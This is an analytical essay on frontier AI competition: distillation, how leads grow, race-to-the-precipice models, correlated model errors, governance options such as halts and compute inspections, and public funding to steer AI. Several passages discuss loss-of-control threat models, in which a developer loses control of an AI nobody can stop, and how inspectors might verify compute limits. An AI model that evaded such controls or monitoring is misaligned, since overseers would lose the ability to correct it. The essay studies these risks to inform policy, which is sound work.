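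Distillation helps followers more directly. The Next Web reported that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models on 8 September 2026. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

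People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the first supports tighter restrictions and the second gives more credit to Chinese engineers.

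If the American official is right, a leader could slow its followers by limiting access to its models, because selling its best model gives rivals a chance to distil it. But keeping that model private would mean giving up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

### Six months behind at two speeds

Suppose a leader improves by 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and a follower is six months behind, so the gap is 5 points. If the leader's pace then doubles to 20 points a year, how the gap changes depends on how fast the follower improves.

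| What the follower does | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its own pace at the same time | 5 points (3 months) | 5 points (3 months) |
| Matches each of the leader's models six months later | 10 points (6 months) | 10 points (6 months) |
| Continues at its old pace | 15 points (9 months) | 25 points (15 months) |

A developer that relies on distillation or published research is likely to resemble the follower that copies each model after a delay. Someone who measures that follower's lag only in months would miss that the gap in ability has doubled. If the leader's pace doubled again, to 40 points a year, a follower six months behind would soon trail by 20 points.

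The effect is worse for developers that start further back. One engineer estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models. If the leader doubled its speed and a developer stayed two years behind, the gap would eventually equal four years of progress at the leader's old speed.

### When a constant lag is harmless

A six-month lead makes little difference when a job needs only a certain level of ability. Once a model can translate a tax form accurately, a more capable one would do the job little better. The follower reaches that level six months later and can then do the work for as long as the forms stay much the same. Faster progress even helps with work like this, because the follower reaches the required level sooner.

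A lag is dangerous when people use AI against each other. A hospital that defends its network with an open-weight model may face an attacker who has the newest closed one. If the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month-old model leaves the hospital as exposed as a year-old model once would have. Catching up later will not recover records that an attacker has already stolen. The hospital could protect itself by buying the leader's model, if the leader will sell it.

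The same six-month lag could be fatal to a rival company if AI crossed an important threshold during that time. For example, if only one developer had AI that could do all its research, it would have half a year to improve that AI before the follower reached the same point. Whether that would be enough time depends on how fast the improvements came and how many chips the leader had.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes how a lead might also grow through sales. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and both can spend the money on compute. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would have 6 to 11 times the other's revenue after two years. But tenfold growth is unlikely to continue for long, and Todd notes that competition from open models keeps prices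 down.

Military history gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead is always decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Even a four-year lead did not end the rivalry. The United States had few bombs at first, its leaders did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, and Soviet spies sped that programme up. AI could be different if it let its owner disable an opponent's weapons without starting a war, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

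### What could hold a leader back

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, but that running it still takes computing time, electricity and clean data. Faster researchers may end up waiting longer for the same chips. Some ideas also need a large training run to show whether they work, which can take weeks.

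METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this conclusion is.

Shortages of chips and energy limit how fast the leading developer can move. But the leader can outbid poorer rivals for both, so the shortages protect other developers only if several of them already have large data centres, as OpenAI and Google do.

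Leaks and theft reduce the lead. Researchers who change companies take what they know with them. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps even the weights. A thief would still need enough chips to use what it stole, so theft would help a large state far more than a small laboratory.

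For now, a few companies seem more likely to pull ahead together than one is to pull ahead alone. The leading companies have similar models and enough compute to use AI in their own research, while universities, charities and most governments do not. Models from these other developers could still handle routine work, but they would no longer be real alternatives in cyber defence and other contests where the side with the newest model wins.

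### What to watch until the end of 2028

| Evidence | Would favour a runaway lead | Would favour catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the leading companies | One company stays clearly ahead for a year or more | First place keeps changing hands |
| Lag of the best open-weight models | It grows well beyond six or seven months | It shrinks while the frontier speeds up |
| Outside assessments like METR's | Only one company shows a large speed-up | Several companies show similar speed-ups |
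| Limits on distillation | Followers fall back soon after losing access | Followers keep improving at the same rate |
| Compute for experiments | Research accelerates with little extra compute | Research slows until new data centres open |

If frontier progress were speeding up, the gap in ability between open-weight models and the frontier would grow even if the lag stayed at six months. Public rankings could also mislead if companies delayed releasing their best models for longer, so assessors would need to see the unreleased ones.

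A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would confirm much of what Lifland and colleagues predict about the speed of AI progress. But it would make a runaway lead more likely only if one company had it long enough to use it before the others built their own. If three companies built one within a few weeks of each other, research could become extremely fast without any of them getting far ahead.

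## Is a world with several AI paths safer or more dangerous?

When several AI developers stay close in capability, none of them can dominate the others, but each has a reason to hurry. A single leading developer would have more time to be careful, but everyone else would have to trust it to use that time well. People who worry about AI therefore disagree about whether a world with several paths is safer, even when they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

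### How a race makes developers careless

The argument that several AI paths are more dangerous than one often starts from a mathematical model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

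A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

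s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if the answer is more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it gives up little by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

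| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. So does knowledge of each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

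Extra teams can reduce the risk in one situation, when μ is 5 and precautions slow a team only a little compared with the differences in capability. With e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

The finding about knowledge also doesn't always hold. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and finds that letting rivals see each other's capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when a small lead is enough to decide the race. Otherwise, sharing this information reduces the risk, because rivals who discover they are far apart compete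 less. Today's leading companies can see from public rankings that they are close, so this knowledge may do harm without bringing much of the benefit.

### Does the danger itself slow anyone down?

In most later models, more competitors mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they race even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But a government project that put safety first could make the private companies more cautious, so adding a developer does not always increase the risk.

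Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 53 per cent for two racing companies, 75 per cent for three and 81 per cent for four or five. With three companies, a common rule limiting the compute each one uses to make AI more capable would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan fitted his model to the 75 per cent figure, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When he fits it to 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. The model still offers a useful comparison, in which three companies under a common rule are far safer than two without one.

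Researchers disagree about whether a large enough danger would make companies slow down voluntarily. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because a catastrophe would harm every company equally, whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect whether a company goes first or waits.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two companies can speed up or pause at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore makes both companies safer. The companies race when the danger is low, but racing at full speed forever is no longer a stable outcome once the danger is high enough. In between, either can happen. Much depends on what a company expects its rival to do after it stops, because stopping seems pointless if the rival would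 cause the same disaster anyway.

Experiments provide a little evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. The 338 players in the main analysis were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind.

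That fits the idea that rivalry matters more than the size of the danger. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. Each player's unsafe moves also endangered only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

### The one-failure argument

Plurality could be dangerous even if nobody raced. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. Each then has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding one. If their risks are independent, the chance that all n developers avoid a disaster is 0.98^n, and the chance of at least one disaster is

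1 − 0.98^n

If each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with five developers and 33 per cent with twenty. Twenty developers would each have to cut their risk to about 0.1 per cent to make the world as safe as it would be with one developer at 2 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about great powers that each accept some risk of losing control of their AI, and calls the result "global Russian roulette".

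The calculation assumes that each developer's risk stays the same however many others there are. If the race models are right, that risk rises with the number of developers. But many developers can't cause a disaster of this size, so a university with a small translation model should not count as one of the twenty. A single developer might also be less careful than each of five would be. If its risk were 10 per cent, the world would be no safer than with five developers at 2 per cent each.

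The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because the leading companies use similar designs and training methods. A flaw in one model may exist in the others. In the middle column below, half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw they all share, and half from its own mistakes.

| Number of developers | Independent risks | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
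| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

Shared flaws weaken the argument that more developers make at least one failure more likely, because each new developer adds less new risk. But they also remove the main safety benefit of having several developers, which is that all of them are unlikely to fail. If five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about three in a billion if their risks are independent, but about 1 per cent if half of the risk is shared.

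Which of these figures matters depends on the disaster. If one company's model gives hospitals bad advice, they can switch to another, so the relevant figure is the chance that every model fails. If one developer loses control of an AI that nobody can stop, the others' good models may be no help, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one model fails.

Similar technology may also change how companies behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding when to release AI that might be unsafe. The more alike their technologies are, the more likely they are to release too early. This is because a head start is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. If the companies' own tests are unreliable, they may instead release too late, as each waits to see what goes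 wrong with the other's product.

### What plurality protects

A world with a single AI developer could be dangerous even if the AI never failed. Whoever controlled the AI could use it against political opponents or set terms that no customer or government could refuse. This risk is greatest if the developer gains a decisive lead, but a company or ministry could abuse a monopoly without ruling the world.

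Having several AI suppliers limits what each can demand but does less to restrain their customers. Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude had less force because the Pentagon could switch to other models.

Having several AI paths also keeps alternatives available. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in large language models that nobody could fix, they would need another approach. LawZero and AMI Labs are each working on one. To serve as a backup, an approach only has to survive, as neural networks did for decades, so this benefit does not require many developers at the frontier.

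The third benefit, avoiding common flaws, is the easiest to test. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that many organisations can each have good reason to adopt the same algorithm but end up worse off overall because they all make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes this result as the first formal treatment of "algorithmic monoculture". Buying from different companies avoids the problem only if their models make different mistakes.

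Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

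Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty employers, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, because every employer was filling the same kind of job, but a good applicant whom one model underrated was also less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the choices had been unrelated.

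Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions about events that had already happened. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are now old. The figure also probably exaggerates how alike they were, because when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently.

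*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has a related weakness, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how much agreement researchers assume is normal and which models and questions they choose. The figures of 60 per cent and 0.77 are therefore not the chance that two models share a dangerous flaw. Neither study tested for anything like a hidden tendency to deceive people.

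Even so, the evidence is strong enough to show that models from three companies are not three independent safeguards. A hospital that uses a second company's model to check the first will miss some errors that both make. It is less clear whether a different technology would catch more of these errors. Kim and colleagues compared models with different basic designs, but nearly all were language models that had learned from similar text. An AI that learned mostly from video might make quite different mistakes.

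### Four ways to govern the frontier

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers the technology extremely dangerous. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) The paper does not say how many AI paths each response involves, so the second column below is inferred from its descriptions.

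| Scenario | Paths at the frontier | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | None during the halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | One, if it succeeds | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | Several, mostly companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Several, all held back | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

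Barnett and Scher prefer the first. Countries would build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They would eventually use it to halt frontier development until researchers could show it was safe to continue, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher admit that such a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy.

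In the national project, the US government would race to build advanced AI and use it to take control of AI development worldwide. Under light regulation, companies would carry on much as they do now. Barnett and Scher expect that some companies would publish very capable models that terrorists could use. In the last scenario, countries would threaten to sabotage any rival that moved too fast. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI model but weak enough for other governments to monitor the work and interfere.

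The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and someone who thought AI was easier to control would fill in the table differently. Even on their assumptions, though, reducing the number of paths is not enough for safety. They rate the risk of losing control as high both for one national project and for many lightly regulated companies. They object to anyone building such systems before researchers know how to control them.

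Different kinds of AI development could continue even if work at the frontier stopped. A hospital could still use a small model to read scans, and a university could still improve its Romansh translations. How much of this work could go on would depend on where governments set the limit.

### The case for decentralised governance

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) doubt that one global authority could manage AI. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, they argue for many overlapping bodies, including national regulators, safety institutes, standards organisations and groups of like-minded countries. They oppose proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because they think such proposals are premature.

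Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model, where data can take another route if one connection fails. In the same way, if one regulator is slow or makes a mistake, another may act. Countries can also try different rules and learn from the results. Kerry and colleagues expect some of these efforts to succeed and others to fail, which they regard as useful experimentation. They think AI changes too quickly for any single body to understand all of it.

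This argument is about the bodies that govern AI, so it does not show that having many developers is safe. A country could have five regulators and only one AI company, or the reverse. The argument works well for problems that people can notice and correct, such as a biased hiring tool. It works less well for a catastrophe that leaves the world unable to recover and correct its mistake. A developer might also move to the country with the weakest rules.

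Kerry and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties. They note that the internet's loose organisation helped harmful information to spread, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. They also accept that limits on military AI would have to begin with an agreement between the United States and China, which means a network would depend on its two most powerful members for those limits.

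### Common limits for the most dangerous work

A compromise would be to set shared limits on the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies requested roughly this in July 2026, in a letter that, according to Willison (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The proposal concerns AI that builds better AI and would not affect most universities or hospitals.

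Some people would draw the line elsewhere. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* separates full AGI, which it calls AI "outside the Gates", from other AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes a proposed "AI cartel" that would distinguish military uses from civilian ones. That distinction would be difficult to make when soldiers and office workers use versions of the same model.

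Limits would have to apply to all the leading developers at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down alone. Gan's model suggests that doing so would also achieve little. If one of three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule itself would bring.

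Developers also need to know that their rivals are obeying. Fortune (2026) describes arms control as one possible model, with mutual limits and ways to check them. Inspectors would need a limit they could measure, and compute is the obvious choice because large data centres are hard to hide. But the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more developers under inspection.

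Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to develop its next model. In Gan's model, racing companies use half their compute to make AI more capable, while the common rule allows only 0.06 per cent. A company could break such a rule with a tiny part of a data centre. A looser rule that delayed AI by no more than a year would allow 7.7 per cent, which might be easier to check, but it would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher say that how to monitor compute during a halt is still an open question.

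Checks would need to cover unreleased models as well as released ones. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic invited METR to examine unreleased models, but inspectors could not depend on being invited. The United States and China would each have to admit inspectors they did not choose, or find a way to check without inspectors.

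This need for openness seems to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The teams in the paper's model have no agreement to enforce, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Inspectors could reduce the conflict by reporting whether each developer was within the limit, without revealing how capable its models were.

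Gan also considers having every company publish its findings on making AI more capable as soon as it has them. No company would then gain a lead by hurrying, and in the model they all slow to the pace of the common rule. But terrorists could read the findings, and so could any developer that had not agreed to publish its own.

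## Can public money and purchasing change what kind of AI gets built?

Governments and foundations can pay for kinds of AI that companies neglect. But a project may stop when its grant runs out, so a funder who wants lasting change needs people to keep working in the new direction without further help. Economists have studied this problem most closely in energy, where governments want inventors to turn away from fossil fuels.

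### How a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect

According to the theory of directed technical change, the prospect of profit influences what people invent as well as how much. While energy prices were stable, for example, makers of air conditioners found ways to sell them more cheaply. After oil prices jumped, they made air conditioners that used less energy.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models researchers who can improve either a clean technology or a dirty one. Their choice depends on price, market size and existing knowledge. A scarce product sells for more, which favours work on the less developed technology. But an improvement earns more when many people use the product, and researchers get further by building on something that already works well. If buyers can easily swap one technology for the other, market size and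 existing knowledge outweigh price. Researchers then work on whichever technology is ahead and widen its lead, an effect much like lock-in but driven by research.

The size of these effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. At an elasticity of 3, one of the values in the paper, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of clean energy raises its relative use by 3 per cent. Suppose that each round of research improves a technology by 10 per cent, and that everyone is working on the dirty one. With the paper's other standard values, the model gives

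profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = 0.97 × (C/D)^(4/3)

where C and D are the quality of the clean and dirty technologies. If C is 50 and D is 100, clean research pays only about 38 per cent as much as dirty research. A government would have to add about 160 per cent to the profits of clean research to make it the better choice.

With that subsidy, all the researchers switch. The clean technology improves by 10 per cent a round and reaches 107 after eight rounds, while the dirty one stays at 100. Clean research now pays better even without the subsidy, so the government can end it and nobody switches back. If the government instead waits five rounds before acting, the dirty technology reaches 161, and the subsidy has to start at about 390 per cent and last for 13 rounds.

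With these values, redirecting research reduces the use of the dirty technology only if the elasticity is at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still shifts research to the clean technology, but dirty production keeps growing because clean progress makes the whole economy richer. Only permanent regulation would then prevent a disaster. Below 1, the two technologies complement each other, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect even on research.

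The same distinction applies to AI. A foundation that only wants an alternative to exist can succeed by getting some researchers to work on it, but a government that wants people to give up a dangerous kind of AI needs one they will accept as a close replacement.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing the dirty technology as well as subsidising clean research. In one of their examples, a government that relied on a carbon tax alone would have to set it 40 times higher at the start.

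### Cars, wartime research and solar power

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They followed 3,412 companies from 1986 to 2005 and counted the inventions each tried to patent in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed inventions for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those for petrol and diesel engines as dirty. Companies sell in different countries, so a rise in Japanese fuel tax affects Toyota more than General Motors. The researchers could therefore compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

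A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Companies had been filing far more dirty patents than clean ones, so the number of dirty patents fell by more than the number of clean patents rose. Companies that already had 10 per cent more clean patents produced about 3 per cent more new ones. Companies also invented more clean technology when their inventors lived near other people inventing it.

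Public research subsidies had no measurable effect on clean patents, which surprised the researchers. The subsidies were associated with slightly more patents for fuel-efficient engines, probably because most of the money went to energy efficiency. A government that funds "better AI" in general terms may likewise get a better version of what companies already make.

The result for fuel prices is fairly strong but not conclusive. One of the alternative statistical methods gave a much smaller effect on clean patents, although Aghion and colleagues have good reasons to think this method suits their data poorly.

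There is better evidence from the Second World War that public research money can change what gets invented. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on more than 2,200 contracts for work on radar, penicillin and other wartime needs. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces the patents that came from this work and compares places and technical fields that received a lot of the funding with those that received little. The well-funded ones were still producing more patents in the 1970s, decades after the office had closed, and American invention as a whole had shifted towards the fields the office supported.

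Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effect mainly to companies and researchers gathering in the same places and building on one another's work, much as the theory predicts. Cold War defence spending may also explain some of it.

Governments can help make a technology cheaper by creating customers for it, as they did with solar power. In today's money, solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019. American public agencies paid for much of the early research. From 2000 a German law guaranteed solar producers a high price for 20 years, which households paid for through their electricity bills. Chinese manufacturers then built huge factories to supply this market. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012.

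Solar power was unusually well suited to public funding and purchasing. Electricity from a panel does the same work as electricity from coal while the sun is shining, and every extra panel gave manufacturers more practice at making an almost identical product. Governments also had little competition in shaping the market, because for decades few customers would pay the full price.

Countries can also stay on different technological paths for a long time. *Green Innovation* (Hémous, 2024) attributes much of the difference in carbon emissions per person between otherwise similar countries to their technology choices.

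### Why AI is harder to redirect

Private companies already spend heavily on AI. The largest American cloud companies invested more than $265 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The National Science Foundation's award for NAIRR's new centre is $35 million, about as much as those companies invested every 70 minutes.

This undermines an important part of the energy model, in which a large enough subsidy draws every researcher away from the dirty technology, which then stops improving. No realistic subsidy would stop large language models from improving in this way. If the dirty technology in the earlier example kept improving by 5 per cent a round, the clean one would need about 15 rounds to catch up instead of eight. If both improved at the same rate, the clean one would never catch up.

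AI also changes faster than most public programmes can. Germany could promise to buy solar power for 20 years because a panel from the first year would still be useful in the last. A government that made the same promise for a particular kind of language model would soon be paying for something obsolete. Even choosing what to fund can take longer than a generation of models lasts.

On the other hand, a new approach to AI can borrow more from the dominant one than renewable energy could from fossil fuels. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that progress in fossil fuels does not carry over to clean energy. Someone developing a world model can use the same chips as a language-model company, start from its open weights and have its coding agents write much of the software. A modest grant could therefore fund substantial progress on an alternative, provided the leading companies keep sharing or selling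 these things.

*Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, argues that governments should steer AI towards public value and have been too timid so far. They may well have been timid, but the amounts of money involved suggest that being bolder will not be enough on its own. Public funders will probably do better by looking for work that companies have barely touched, as was once the case with solar power.

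### Steering AI to help workers

The best-developed economic case for steering AI is about jobs. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines when a government should favour technology that raises demand for workers, even if it produces less in total.

Their answer depends on how well the government can redistribute income. In a 2021 draft of the paper, they show that if it could move money between people at no cost, it should choose the most productive technology and share the proceeds. But real taxes and benefits are wasteful, and voters may not support large transfers for long, so it can be worth giving up some output for a technology that raises workers' pay.

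Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see.

| Technology | Total output | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces workers, today | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| AI that assists workers, today | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| AI that replaces workers, later | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| AI that assists workers, later | 150 | 50 | 100 |

Today, steering toward the assisting technology gives workers 10 more and costs owners 15. If owners lose 2 for every 1 that workers gain through taxes and benefits, giving workers the same 10 that way would cost owners 20, so steering is better. Later, steering gives workers 30 more but costs owners 180, while redistribution would give workers the same 30 and cost owners 60.

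Korinek and Stiglitz find a similar pattern in their model. As machines reduce the value of labour, steering at first becomes more worthwhile. Past a threshold, its benefits decline, and the government should rely more on redistribution. Steering can then aim to improve people's lives more directly instead of making them more productive at work.

Nobody knows when AI will reach that threshold. If the forecasters who expect AI to beat top experts at almost everything within a few years are right, AI could reach it before a new research programme has produced anything. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek proposes steering AI now and using the time this gains to build new ways of sharing income, such as a payment to everyone that grows with income from sources other than work.

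*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that redistributing income by taxing the workers who gain from AI could leave every group better off, but that the tax rate needed rises as AI becomes more productive. A country whose AI comes from foreign companies may also be unable to tax much of the new income. Such a country has more reason to keep steering AI development, although it probably has less influence over what those companies build.

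### Can officials tell which AI will help workers?

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, thinks public money and purchasing cannot change what kind of AI gets built. Its essay *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* points out that even inventors often fail to foresee how people will use their work. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964.

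Advocates of steering often want to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Supermarket self-checkouts are the usual example. An official trying to identify a so-so technology in advance would have to predict how people will use it, how much more productive it will make companies, whether those companies or their suppliers will then hire more people, and what later inventions it might make possible.

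EIG uses the mechanical telephone switch to show how easily steering could go wrong. The switches put many American telephone operators out of work, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less. But later groups of young women found other work without a lasting loss, and the switches led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on. EIG would have helped the operators and left the technology alone. It also fears that the largest AI companies would write any rules for steering, because they know far more than the officials.

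This is a strong argument against asking officials to approve or reject individual inventions, but governments can steer technology without doing that. Fuel taxes encouraged cleaner cars without officials choosing between batteries and hydrogen. Acemoglu takes a similar position in *Distorted Innovation* (2023), assuming that companies and scientists are best at experimenting but that the market can still push them in the wrong direction.

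Governments already influence what kind of AI gets built, whether they mean to or not. Korinek and Stiglitz note that labour is the most heavily taxed part of the economy, which gives companies a reason to replace people. They also find that companies whose workers have bargaining power will choose technology that makes those workers easier to replace, even when it makes production less efficient. A government could reduce taxes on labour without having to forecast the effects of any particular AI model.

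EIG accepts that public grants helped create the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but says nobody awarding such grants asks how the results will affect demand for labour. INET's article proposes that funders start asking. EIG's doubts seem justified here, because applicants would have a strong incentive to promise good jobs and nobody could check the promise for years.

An official can test today whether a model works in Romansh, runs on a hospital's own computers or comes with its training data, but would have to predict how it will affect employment. Public money is therefore better suited to supporting a path of AI development with features that people can check than one chosen for its expected effect on jobs.

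### Research grants and public compute

Research grants favour universities, nonprofits and young companies with unproven ideas. Sabrina Howell (2017) studied grants to small energy companies by comparing applicants that US officials had ranked just above and just below the cut-off. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent, mainly by paying for a prototype. Much larger follow-up grants had no such effect.

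The best evidence from AI also comes from small, early grants, such as a US military agency's funding for statistical speech recognition and Canadian support for neural networks. These two successes do not show how often such grants work. But the US agency was also funding rule-based speech programs at the time, which suggests that funders should spread their money across several approaches.

Public compute favours universities and national projects that already have skilled people. An early example is BLOOM, an open-weight model slightly larger than GPT-3, which about a thousand volunteer researchers completed in 2022. They trained it on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM could write in 46 human languages, and outsiders could inspect its training data. But within a year many researchers had moved to Meta's Llama models, and BLOOM never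 had a successor of comparable importance.

A single grant of computing time can be enough to train and release a model, but keeping it competitive takes repeated grants. Apertus has done better at this because Switzerland has kept giving its developers time on the same supercomputer.

### Prizes

A prize favours small teams and outsiders, because the sponsor pays for a result without deciding in advance who can achieve it. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of desert fastest. No vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year five vehicles completed a similar course, and a Stanford University team won $2 million.

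A prize can speed up a technology without affecting who eventually controls it. The contest greatly advanced self-driving cars, but their development did not stay in universities. Google hired the leader of the Stanford team and members of several other teams, and in 2009 it began the project that became Waymo.

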